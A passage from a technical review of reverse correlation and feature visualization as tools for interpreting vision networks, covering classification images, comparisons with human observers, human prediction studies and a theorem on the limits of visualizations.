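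The method nearly failed on ImageNet, where a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin gave several pretrained networks a million structured noise images. ResNet-152 never chose 564 of the classes, and GoogLeNet put every image into the same class. When one class receives all the noise, its average contains no information about the network, and the other 999 classes have no average. Classifying 50,000 photographs with ResNet-152's average images gave the correct label for 0.18% of them, or about 90, while guessing would get 50 right.

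Borji and Lin blame the empty classes on too few samples, and also note that the noise was 32 by 32 pixels while the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224. More samples of the same noise seem unlikely to help much with GoogLeNet, since a million samples all got the same label. Olah and colleagues could make pictures for GoogLeNet's units because a gradient shows how to raise a class score even when that score is far from the highest. An experimenter who can see the scores can also correlate them with the noise, but one who sees only labels needs a base image close to the boundary between two classes.

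### Recovering features that the experimenters planted

A stricter test for a nonlinear network is to train it to use a particular feature and see whether that feature appears in its classification images. Borji and Lin put a small x in the top left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabeled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified normal digits almost perfectly but classified every zero with an x as a one. Its classification images showed strong activity where the x had been. The same happened with a c-shaped mark that made the network classify eights as nines, and with an H-shaped mark that made it classify birds as cats.

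For comparison, they averaged the gradient of the network's training loss over the training images. The mark was visible in this average too, but only faintly. One likely reason is that the loss is almost flat wherever the network already answers confidently and correctly, so most training images contribute little.

This is some of the best evidence that reverse correlation can find what a nonlinear network uses, because the correct location was known in advance. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch real tampering, because Borji and Lin knew where to look, and they show example pictures but don't report how often an inspector would find a mark or raise a false alarm.

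They also tested whether mixing a classification image into a digit could change the network's output, and found that it shifted the output toward the intended label, but only weakly. When the classification image made up one-fifth of the mix, the network gave the intended label 21% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. The same proportion of an average training image produced the intended label almost every time, though the change to the digit was easy to see.

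Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, checked the method in a similar way before using it on a question whose answer they didn't know. They replaced the output layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs, with a single node. Using 22,000 wire-frame shapes, they trained only the weights into that node to tell "fat" shapes, whose vertical sides bulge outwards, from "thin" ones, whose sides curve inwards. The network misclassified 4.8% of new shapes.

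They then fixed the shape's position, lowered its contrast until the network was right about 75% of the time, and ran 100,000 noisy trials. The network called thin shapes fat more often than it called fat shapes thin, so they computed a second image alongside the usual classification image by correlating each pixel with the node's continuous activity. Both images highlighted the curved sides, the only parts that differed between the shapes.

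### Does a network fill in a missing edge?

The main experiment by Baker and colleagues used four discs with missing wedges, the kind of display Murray and Gold had used to test bubbles. Noise in the empty gaps between the discs affects whether people call the illusory square fat or thin, and Baker and colleagues tested whether it also affects AlexNet's answers.

They trained the output node on discs joined by real curved lines, which should have taught the network to use the space between the discs. The error rate was 2.7%. The correlation map showed both the discs and the lines when the noisy test displays included the lines, but only the discs when the lines were removed. Without the lines, the network could still do the task, but noise in the gaps had no visible effect on its answers.

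The result with real lines makes the blank gaps more convincing because it shows that the method can detect the use of that region. Still, a blank average doesn't prove that the pixels have no effect. A unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative would also leave the gaps blank, and so might a nonlinear network that uses the gaps only when they contain a strong enough line. Baker and colleagues acknowledge nonlinearity and report similar preliminary results from a general linear model, but that doesn't help much because such a model still gives each pixel one weight. Adding a faint line to the gaps and gradually increasing its contrast would be a more useful test.

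They also note that people saw the displays for only 500 milliseconds and might rely on single discs if given longer, while nobody can limit a feedforward network's viewing time. Timing doesn't seem to explain differences between people and networks in general. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared the errors that people and ten networks made on images shown for different lengths of time. At every duration, the networks agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and shortening the duration didn't increase the networks' agreement with people. That study didn't use illusory contours, so it makes the timing explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

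### Two networks that judge faces differently

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, had people and networks classify faces as male or female under the same kind of noise. Each image was a face halfway between the average man and the average woman, overlaid with the striped noise common in face research, which had 4,092 random contrasts at five levels of detail.

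Song and colleagues used VGG-Face as one observer. This network had been trained to identify more than 2,600 people from over two million photographs. After further training on gender, it classified 98.6% of test faces correctly. They showed the network 20,000 noisy faces and showed 16 people 1,000 each. The network's classification image correlated at 0.73 with the people's combined image.

AlexNet got the same further training and classified 89.3% of faces correctly, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. The two networks differ in architecture as well as training, so Song and colleagues also tested VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but learned to recognize objects. Its classification image was also largely unlike the human one. Song and colleagues conclude that a network needs experience of identifying individual faces to judge gender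 as people do.

The agreement depends heavily on the level of detail. In the table, more cycles per image mean finer stripes. The design of the noise determines the number of contrasts at each level.

| Cycles per image | Random contrasts | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
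| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

At 8 cycles, AlexNet and VGG-Face agree with people equally well. Nearly all the difference between the networks comes from the two coarsest levels, which together have only 60 contrasts. With 12 independent contrasts, two unrelated pictures would typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, so AlexNet's −0.28 could easily be due to chance, but VGG-Face's 0.87 is too high for that.

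The low correlations for fine detail may mean that VGG-Face and people use different details, or that the images contain too much random error to tell. Even if two observers had identical templates, the expected correlation would be only √(0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.35, if random error made up three-quarters of the variance in one image and half in the other. In the human data, 12 of the 4,092 contrasts had a statistically significant effect, and 9 of those were at the two coarsest levels. Comparing the images from two halves of the human trials would show how high the correlation could be.

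Song and colleagues also tested whether the classification images could separate women from men in real photographs. They used each image as a template to score 26,902 aligned faces, then measured the gap between the average scores for women and men in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for VGG-Face's image, 1.58 for the human one and 0.30 for a scrambled image. If the scores follow bell curves, either of the first two templates would classify about 79% of the faces correctly with the best cutoff.

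AlexNet's classification image gave a gap of −0.35, so it separated the faces slightly in the wrong direction. Yet AlexNet gets 89.3% of real faces right, so the image didn't capture the information the network uses to classify them. The average slope around a noisy, gender-neutral face may poorly describe how AlexNet treats clear photographs. The correlation of −0.04 therefore shows that AlexNet and people react differently to the same noise, but it is much weaker evidence that they use different information in ordinary faces.

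I also don't think the experiment isolates the effect of learning to identify individuals. VGG-Face learned only from faces, while the other two networks learned from photographs of many kinds of objects. A network trained on the same faces for a different task, such as judging age, would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the pictures.

### Varying the face instead of the pixels

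*Time^2* (2026), a framework for studying visual perception over time, notes that experimenters can randomly sample any feature space instead of pixels, including the features of a deep network. For faces, a 3D generator lets the experimenter vary the shape of a nose or jaw directly.

A group at the University of Glasgow first combined such a generator with masks. In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to recognize 2,000 generated people, and it reached 99% accuracy. They then ran a bubbles experiment with 12,000 trials at each of ten hole densities. The network relied on features in four of the five bands of detail, from the eyebrows and nose to the coarse layout of the face, whereas people rely mainly on a narrower middle band. Removing the finest band from frontal faces lowered accuracy from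 100% to 97%, and removing the two finest lowered it to 16%. The training set included no blurred faces, which may explain some of that drop.

In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) went on to compare networks with individual people. Fourteen participants judged randomly generated faces against their memory of four colleagues. On each of 1,800 trials, a participant picked the most similar of six faces and rated the similarity from 1 to 6. The researchers also trained five networks on about three million generated faces. The networks had the same architecture but different tasks, such as naming the person or reconstructing the picture.

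The reverse correlation had three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts a participant's ratings from a network's internal activations, and let it choose a face on every trial.
2. Relate each shape and texture setting of the chosen faces to the predicted ratings.
3. Use the resulting slopes to build a face, exaggerated by the amount that gives the highest response.

The result is a 3D face template for each network, which Daube and colleagues could compare with the participant's template and with a scan of the real colleague. The network that best matched people had learned to reconstruct the front view of a face seen from any angle. But the linear model had already fitted every network to the participant's ratings, so some resemblance was built in. The ranking of the networks is more informative than the resemblance itself, because all of them were fitted in the same way.

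Step 3 also illustrates a link with feature visualization. A model that was linear in the face settings predicted that ratings would rise without limit as its template was exaggerated. The ratings predicted by the network-based models peaked at a particular level of exaggeration, beyond which adding more of the template made the face less like the colleague.

The most useful part of the study compares the networks with a very simple model, which described each picture using 512 principal components, the patterns of pixels that vary most across the faces. This model predicted human ratings nearly as well as the best networks, and its features looked very similar to theirs at first. Daube's team then made new versions of the four colleagues' faces, turned by 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. In each version they exaggerated either the features that reverse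 correlation had marked as relevant or the remaining features. Twelve new people tried to identify the faces.

New observers recognized the colleagues more often in new pictures that exaggerated the relevant features, which supports the recovered features. The view-invariant network came closest to human accuracy overall. The principal components failed when the viewpoint changed, although they did slightly better than the view-invariant network on the aged faces. If the study had only tested how well models predicted ratings, a model of raw pixels would have seemed like a good account of how people recognize a face.

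### Equal accuracy with different templates

Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep*, applied the same lesson to a very simple task, in which the observer decides which of two places in a noisy display contains a bright bar. Neri varied the contrast and the signal-to-noise ratio, then compared people with networks at three levels. The coarsest was sensitivity, which is how reliably the observer finds the bar, followed by the classification image and then a second-order analysis.

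*machine learning*, a page on Neri's website, shows the results for LeNet-5, a small network originally built to read digits. Its sensitivity closely matched people's at every combination of contrast and signal strength, but its classification images differed from theirs, especially in how they changed with those two settings. The second-order results differed even more. Other popular networks and other training methods, including pretraining on a different task, gave similar mismatches.

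Neri tested the most obvious explanation for this mismatch, which is that networks can't compute what people compute. Neri built a circuit that imitates human responses and trained networks to copy its answers to random input. These networks also learned the detailed human-like patterns. The usual architectures can therefore represent the patterns, but training a network to find the bar doesn't produce them.

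Neri's page also describes unpublished work in which nine people looked for a bar in natural scenes, over about 130,000 trials. The bar was either aligned with the scene's structure or not, and the noise was either artificial or taken from the scene. AlexNet's templates were entirely different from the human ones, while those of SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, seemed to resemble them. VGG gave nearly the same template in all four conditions, as a simple template matcher would. These comparisons are tentative, but they suggest that results from one network shouldn't be generalized to all neural networks.

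### White noise in newer vision models

Most of the networks in these studies date from 2015 or earlier. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the newer DINO family, large vision models that learn from photographs without labels. They fed the models white noise and examined the features that each model computed for every small patch of the image. The strongest directions in the features formed smooth waves or grids across the image, even though neighboring patches of white noise have nothing in common. They call this pareidolia, which means seeing a face or other pattern where there is none.

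To measure how much of this was the same for all noise, they averaged the responses to four noise images and compared that with the average for four others. The recurring part was small in the original DINO and large in DINOv2 and DINOv3. It also mattered for photographs. In one version of DINOv3, 2% of the feature directions, identified from noise alone, accounted for 65% of the variation between patches of a photograph.

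Lin and colleagues compare their method with classification images and call the recurring pattern a template, but the method isn't reverse correlation, because they looked for the part of the response that stays the same rather than for what makes it change. If a response is t + g(n), where t is constant and n is the noise, its covariance with the noise depends only on g(n), so a classification image would miss t. A standard reverse correlation analysis of these models could therefore discard a pattern that strongly affects how they group the parts of a picture.

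Lin and colleagues tested that effect by weakening the noise-derived directions and asking the models to locate the main object in a photograph without labels. For the same version of DINOv3, success on one dataset rose from 42.5% to 68.1%. Strengthening the directions made object discovery worse. By changing the suspected cause and measuring the result, this study went further than the many studies of people or networks that stop at a picture of the template. A comparison of networks that differed only in their training objective also suggested that the objective contributes to the pattern. The pattern remained strong in the final layers when a model had to predict the features of hidden patches, and it faded when the model only had to match different crops of the same photograph.

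### Few studies of vision-language models

Hardly anyone seems to have run reverse correlation on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses other methods. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models judge how similar pairs of natural objects were. A map of the objects built from those judgments predicted people's categorization of them better than a map built from human similarity judgments did. The judgments show which objects a model treats as alike, but not which parts of the pictures it relies on.

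*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) used a form of feature visualization on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. For a word such as "Jupiter", it optimized an image until the model's internal representation of the image matched its representation of the word at the same layer. A separate model then tried to name what the image showed, but without a hint about the category, it could reliably recognize only animals. The paper points out that a recognizable image is evidence that text and images share a representation, but an unrecognizable one may just mean the optimizer failed.

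An earlier study, *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), varied individual attributes of faces to study social judgments in CLIP. Reverse correlation would let researchers infer the attributes from CLIP's responses to noise instead of choosing them in advance. Face researchers already use networks alongside the method, but with people as the observers. For example, *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations* (Albohn, Ziano and colleagues) used generated faces to study how 420 people picture someone with a mental illness. *Reverse correlation images and real faces* (Ueda, 2025) used deep-learning face recognition to study images made from people's memories of faces.

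The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could show an open vision-language model the noisy faces that Song and colleagues used, ask whether each looks trustworthy, and record the probability of "yes" rather than just the answer. For a linear observer that uses all 4,092 contrasts equally, about 37,000 faces would make the expected value of each contrast three times its random error.

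## Do feature visualizations predict how units respond to natural images?

Psychophysicists check a classification image by using its weights as a template to predict how the observer will respond to new images. A feature visualization of a unit deep in a network doesn't supply weights that can be applied to a photograph, so researchers have instead shown people a unit's visualizations and asked them which photographs will activate the unit.

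### Checking a template against overall performance

Absolute efficiency compares an observer with the ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of every pixel. *Classification images predict absolute efficiency* (Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, 2005) proves that one can calculate a noisy linear observer's efficiency from its classification image.

To see why, take an observer who has to tell two known images apart in white noise. Let Δ be the difference between the images, w the template and σ² the variance of the noise at each pixel. The observer's sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average weighted sums for the two images, divided by the standard deviation of the sum:

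d′ = w·Δ / (σ‖w‖) = (‖Δ‖/σ) cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The ideal observer's template is Δ itself, so its sensitivity is ‖Δ‖/σ. Efficiency is the square of the ratio between the two sensitivities, which here is cos²θ. If internal noise adds γ² times as much variance to the decision as the experimenter's noise does, then

efficiency = cos²θ / (1 + γ²)

If the two images differ only on the right but the observer also puts equally strong weights on the left, cos²θ is 0.5, and internal noise as strong as the experimenter's lowers the efficiency to 25%. The classification image's pattern gives cos²θ, and its contrast gives the internal noise, because that noise makes the image fainter. Abbey and colleagues call the part of efficiency that depends on the template "sampling efficiency", and point out that it can be 100% even when internal noise makes the total efficiency much lower.

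The experimenter then measures efficiency directly from the proportion of correct answers. If it matches the predicted efficiency, the linear model is probably adequate. A mismatch is harder to interpret because random error in a classification image reduces its cosine with Δ. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 per pixel, this halves the predicted efficiency unless the analyst corrects for it. In the experiment with four kinds of noise, people slightly outperformed their templates. Neri could not identify why, though earlier studies had found similar gaps with other stimuli.

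Low efficiency doesn't always mean a poor template either. Conrey and Gold (2009) found that people recognized patterns and objects least efficiently in noise made of fine detail, and their simulations suggested that the likely reason was internal noise that grew with contrast. Internal noise can't explain low efficiency in networks with fixed weights. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* reports an efficiency of about 0.00007 for deep networks classifying objects in white noise, so an ideal observer would need only roughly 1/14,000 of the contrast energy.

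Efficiency is a single number, so all templates at the same angle to Δ predict the same value, even if they use very different pixels. Predicting the observer's answer on each trial is a stricter test.

### The best prediction that any model could make

Internal noise limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. Psychophysicists estimate this limit by showing the same displays twice.

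Let q be the probability of the likelier answer to a particular display. The best a model can do is predict that answer, and it will be right with probability q. Someone who sees the display twice gives the same answer both times with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every display, we can calculate it from x, the proportion of answers that the person repeats:

q = (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

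For x = 0.75, this gives a limit of about 85%. But the person might instead be certain about half the displays and guess on the other half, in which case they would still repeat 75% of their answers, but the best model would get only 75% right. Neri judged the template matcher against the range between these two limits. A template that predicts 78% of the answers may therefore be doing almost as well as any model could.

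Neri collected these data by repeating the first 50 trials of a block in a new order. The agreement between the first and repeated answers, together with the percentage of correct answers, also gives an estimate of internal noise. As Neri explained in the later study of noisy bars, a simple model of the decision has only two unknowns, the strength of the signal and the strength of the internal noise, so these two measurements are enough to find both. For example, if there is no signal and the internal noise is as strong as the experimenter's noise, an unbiased observer repeats about 67% of their answers, and a perfect model predicts 75% of them.

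The method works with photographs too. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (2025), people judged which of two patches of natural images lay farther behind the screen. Every trial used new patches, and a second pass repeated all the trials exactly.

Predicting new answers is also a good way to test models with more than one template. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, DiMattina and Baker (2019) studied boundaries between two textures that differ in contrast but not in average brightness, which a single linear filter can't detect. They fitted a small neural network to people's answers, testing each fit on held-back trials. The network accurately predicted performance on displays it hadn't been fitted to. Its weights showed that people used the whole of both textures to distinguish boundaries whose orientations differed by 90 degrees, but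 mainly the region near the edge to judge a tilt of 6 or 7 degrees from vertical.

A network unit normally has no internal noise, so noise doesn't limit how well its activation can be predicted. When people fail to predict it, the cause must be the pictures they saw, how they interpreted them, or the difficulty of the question.

### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can predict activations inside an image classifier. They used GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) and made visualizations with the method of Olah and colleagues.

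On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images synthesized to activate a channel strongly and nine synthesized to activate it as little as possible. Two photographs appeared between these sets, one from among those that activated the channel most and one from among those that activated it least. The participant had to pick the photograph that activated the channel more. In another condition, the reference images were photographs too.

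Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Using channels that Olah and colleagues had identified as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, 23 people were correct 72% of the time with synthesized images and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was higher with photographs in every version, but accuracy with synthesized images differed by 10 points between the two experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

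Participants with photographic references could match photographs by their general look, without knowing which feature the channel responds to. In the earlier example of boats on water, they would usually be right whether the channel responds to the hull or the water. This advantage is fair if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but a score of 92% doesn't show that participants had identified the feature.

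The scores also depend on how extreme the test photographs are. Suppose that a channel's activations follow a bell curve, and that a participant's impression of each photograph has a correlation of r with its activation. The table shows, by direct calculation, how often the participant would be right about a pair with one photograph three standard deviations above the mean and one three below, and about a pair chosen at random.

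| Correlation (r) | Extreme pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 67% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 80% |

Under these assumptions, a correlation of just 0.2 would explain people's 82% accuracy with synthesized images, and 0.3 would explain their 92% accuracy with photographs. With either correlation, people would do only slightly better than chance on randomly chosen photographs. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, so the exact figures are rough, but success with extreme photographs is still weak evidence that people can predict responses to ordinary ones.

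### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If optimization isolates the causes of a unit's response, as Olah and colleagues argued, someone who has seen the visualizations should be able to predict how changing a photograph will affect that response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

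The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. They put one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, if the channel responds to dogs' heads, the copy that hides the head should be the wrong choice.

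The main experiment had five conditions, with 50 participants in each. Four groups saw nine reference images:

- synthesized images
- photographs that strongly activated the channel
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthesized images
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most

The fifth group saw no references. The table adds two simple strategies that use only the test images.

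| References or strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Cover the area with the least variation | 63% |

The paper reports 68% accuracy with synthesized images in its abstract and 67% in its results section. Either figure is slightly higher than accuracy with no reference images, but no higher than accuracy with reference photographs. Much of this accuracy may also have come from common sense about photographs, since always choosing to keep the main object visible is right 63% of the time.

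Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They had to pass attention checks, and two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same task. But participants often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on individual trials, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at most about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those who saw synthesized images were relatively inconsistent, which suggests that they interpreted the same images differently.

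The blurred photographs are the most useful comparison for judging how much of the difficulty came from the visualizations. They showed the important part of each photograph directly, yet people did no better with them than with the visualizations. The question itself may therefore have been hard, or nine examples may not have been enough to show which part of a new photograph matters. People generally did better when the two copies differed more in activation, but many pairs differed only a little.

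The patch was 90 pixels wide and filled with the average color of the area it hid. It may also have affected the channel directly, as masks can. A person could correctly identify a channel's feature and still be unable to predict that effect. So the experiment is good evidence that synthesized images have no special advantage for predicting the effects of covering part of a photograph, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong features.

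### What newer models and methods have changed

In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave people the easier task of choosing between two photographs for units from nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Increasing the size of the model or its training set didn't help either.

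Better visualizations may help more. Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 191 people, using an adapted version of the task in which participants choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. People predicted the network's responses better from MACO's pictures than from older visualizations. This is better evidence of usefulness than a more natural appearance, but to show that synthesized images are worth making for this purpose, researchers also need to test them against photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

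The newest methods leave that question open. A simple follow-up to the EnergyDPS study would be to show people the method's images and ask them to predict the feature's response to new photographs. Researchers are also trying to do without human participants, as in *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans* (2024), by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel. An automated score could cover far more units than people have time to judge, but it would need to be checked against human answers.

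Attribution maps have also done poorly with users. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that the maps were enough to reveal a model's biases in simple cases but did little to help users understand the model in complicated ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a map shows where a model is sensitive but not what it has found there. This partly motivates combining attribution with feature visualization.

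### Do photographs and visualizations activate the same units?

A visualization can activate the right output without activating the same earlier units as photographs. Suppose an output adds up the activity of 100 units in the layer below. Photographs of cats might moderately activate 30 of these, while an optimizer could get a higher total by strongly activating 30 others. The visualization would then be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

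Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in the class outputs of Inception-V1. They chose these outputs because we already know what each one should respond to. Their check works as follows:

1. Pick ten classes at random and make ten visualizations of each class output.
2. Feed these and photographs of the classes through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies.
3. At each layer, measure how similarly two images activate the units, using a rank correlation.
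4. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (S), pairs from different classes (D), and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of its class (V).
5. Calculate (V − D)/(S − D).

A score of 1 means that a cat visualization and a cat photograph activate the layer as similarly as two cat photographs do. A score of 0 means that they activate it no more similarly than a cat photograph and an airplane photograph do. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third.

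Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether the scores could be low just because synthesized images look unfamiliar. They recalculated S and D using photographs from two other collections, including one with no classes from the network's training set. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still produced much more similar activations than a familiar photograph and its visualization did. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although synthesized images may be further from the training photographs than either collection is.

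The evidence is strongest in the middle layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colors, so two images of cats may produce activations barely more similar than those of a cat and an airplane. Dividing by such a small difference makes the score unstable, so Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where S and D differed by less than 0.01. Middle layers are supposed to respond to textures and parts of objects, so we would expect a good visualization of a cat to have more in common with a photograph of a cat there than in early layers.

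Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. That is fair for these class outputs and this visualization method, but it is less clear how far the result applies to units in early layers, whose visualizations pass through fewer layers before reaching the unit. The different routes may help explain why people learned more from photographs in the study by Borowski and colleagues, but that study tested channels inside the network, while this check used final outputs.

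The same paper also shows that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations while leaving its ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

Even a perfect visualization shows only the extremes of a unit's behavior, so better optimization can't remove every problem. Geirhos and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem.

They describe a unit as a function that takes an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualization works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. The viewer can then use any rule to predict the activation for every other image.

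One simple rule is to always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit that has exactly the same visualizations but whose response to some image the rule gets wrong by at least half the range.

A one-pixel image is enough for the proof. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second unit's activation rises steadily to 1 by a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. Their visualizations can be identical, but at a brightness of 0.5 the first unit has an activation of 0 and the second has an activation of 1. Any prediction from the visualizations alone is therefore wrong by at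 least 0.5 for one of the units. We can't even tell from the visualizations whether a unit's activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

Knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't rule out either function, because a large enough network can compute any function made of straight pieces. Knowing that training has found the best possible fit to some data doesn't rule out either one, since each is the best fit for some data. Nor does knowing that the activation never falls as the pixel gets brighter, because this is true of both.

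Some other kinds of knowledge do help. If we know that the activation never changes faster than the brightness, it must rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, so it is 0.5 at the midpoint. Knowing that the function is convex (it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points) rules out some possibilities, but the guaranteed error can still be as large as a quarter of the range.

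### Why the theorem also covers weighted sums

Feature visualization can recover a linear unit's template exactly if the possible images fill a ball. But the theorem limits each pixel separately, so the possible images fill a box, and the image that activates the unit most shows only the signs of its weights.

Here are two units that each take a weighted sum of two pixels, a and b, and add a constant.

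| Image (a, b) | 0.9a − 0.1b + 0.1 | 0.1a − 0.9b + 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have the same maximum activation at (1, 0) and the same minimum at (0, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But the first depends almost entirely on pixel a and the second on pixel b, and their activations are nearly opposite when both pixels are white or both are black.

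This can't happen with only one pixel, because two points determine a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues note that limiting or penalizing the image's magnitude could also make a weighted sum recoverable.

Their theorem slightly understates the problem. The proof treats any two-pixel weighted sum as recoverable if its activation is lowest when both pixels are black. But 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b are both lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, so they also have identical visualizations, even though they give 0.9 and 0.1 at (1, 0).

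### Why people can still beat chance

The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. The theorem rules out a rule that works for every possible unit, while the experiments measured how well people did with particular units from trained networks.

When the theorem offers no guarantee, a visualization can still be quite useful for predicting a linear unit's responses, or it can be almost useless. Suppose we use the signs of such a unit's weights as a template to predict which of two random noise images will activate it more. By direct calculation, we would be right about 79% of the time if the weights follow a bell curve around zero, but only about 53% of the time if the unit has 100 strong weights among 10,000.

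The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible image, including static. A rule that correctly predicted the response to every photograph but got one strange pattern wrong would count as a failure. Someone who only wants to know how a unit responds to photographs needs a much less general rule.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that if people do well on one unit, there must be another with the same visualizations on which they would do badly. That is true, but training may rarely produce the other unit. They note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often networks do learn them. Zimmermann and colleagues partly answered this in 2021 by measuring human performance on a random sample of units. People scored close to chance or somewhat above it on most of those units, very well on a few, and clearly below chance on one.

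It is harder to know in advance which units have trustworthy pictures. To find a way to tell, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people find more linear units easier to interpret. For 84 units, they started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured the angle by which the gradient changed direction during optimization. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity was almost unrelated to the scores. They rightly call this evidence preliminary.

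### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore but not to confirm, and combining it with other methods, such as looking at photographs from the dataset. The experiments support this advice, although in the 2021 study, people who saw both photographs and synthesized images predicted no better than people who saw only one kind.

The better reason is that the two kinds of pictures can mislead us in different ways. Photographs also contain whatever usually accompanies a feature, while an optimizer can find patterns that never occur in photographs. So the photograph of a spoon was a better test of Olah and colleagues' "fur" unit than another photograph of a dog would have been.

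To test such a guess, we need photographs that weren't used to form it. They should include images that activate the unit moderately or not at all, since a description that fits the top nine photographs may fail on the next thousand. Some should also separate features that normally occur together. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on pictures of cows standing on grass. A unit might respond to the grass, while its visualization shows a realistic cow in a field. That picture could pass their similarity check, and every photograph that strongly activates the unit would seem to confirm that it detects cows. Photographs of an empty field and of a cow on a beach would reveal that it responds to the grass.

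## What happens when synthesized preferred images are shown to real neurons?

An optimizer working on a network reads the unit's activation at every step, so its final image is almost certain to excite the unit. We can't compute a living neuron's gradient, so neuroscientists fit a network to the neuron's recorded responses, synthesize an image that excites the fitted copy, and show that image to the animal. The copy may be wrong, especially about images unlike the ones used to fit it, so the image may not excite the real neuron. The cases where it does are therefore the best evidence that activation maximization finds something real.

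### A closed loop in mouse visual cortex

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker and Sinz and their colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,000 different grey photographs, plus 100 others ten times each, and record more than 2,000 neurons with a microscope.
2. Overnight, train a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's eye position, its pupil size and its running speed.
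3. Choose 150 neurons. For each one, start from white noise and use gradient ascent to find the image that most excites the model neuron. Blurring and a filter that weakens fine detail act as the image prior.
4. Give all the synthesized images and control images the same average brightness and contrast.
5. On later days, find the same neurons again and show them each image 20 times.

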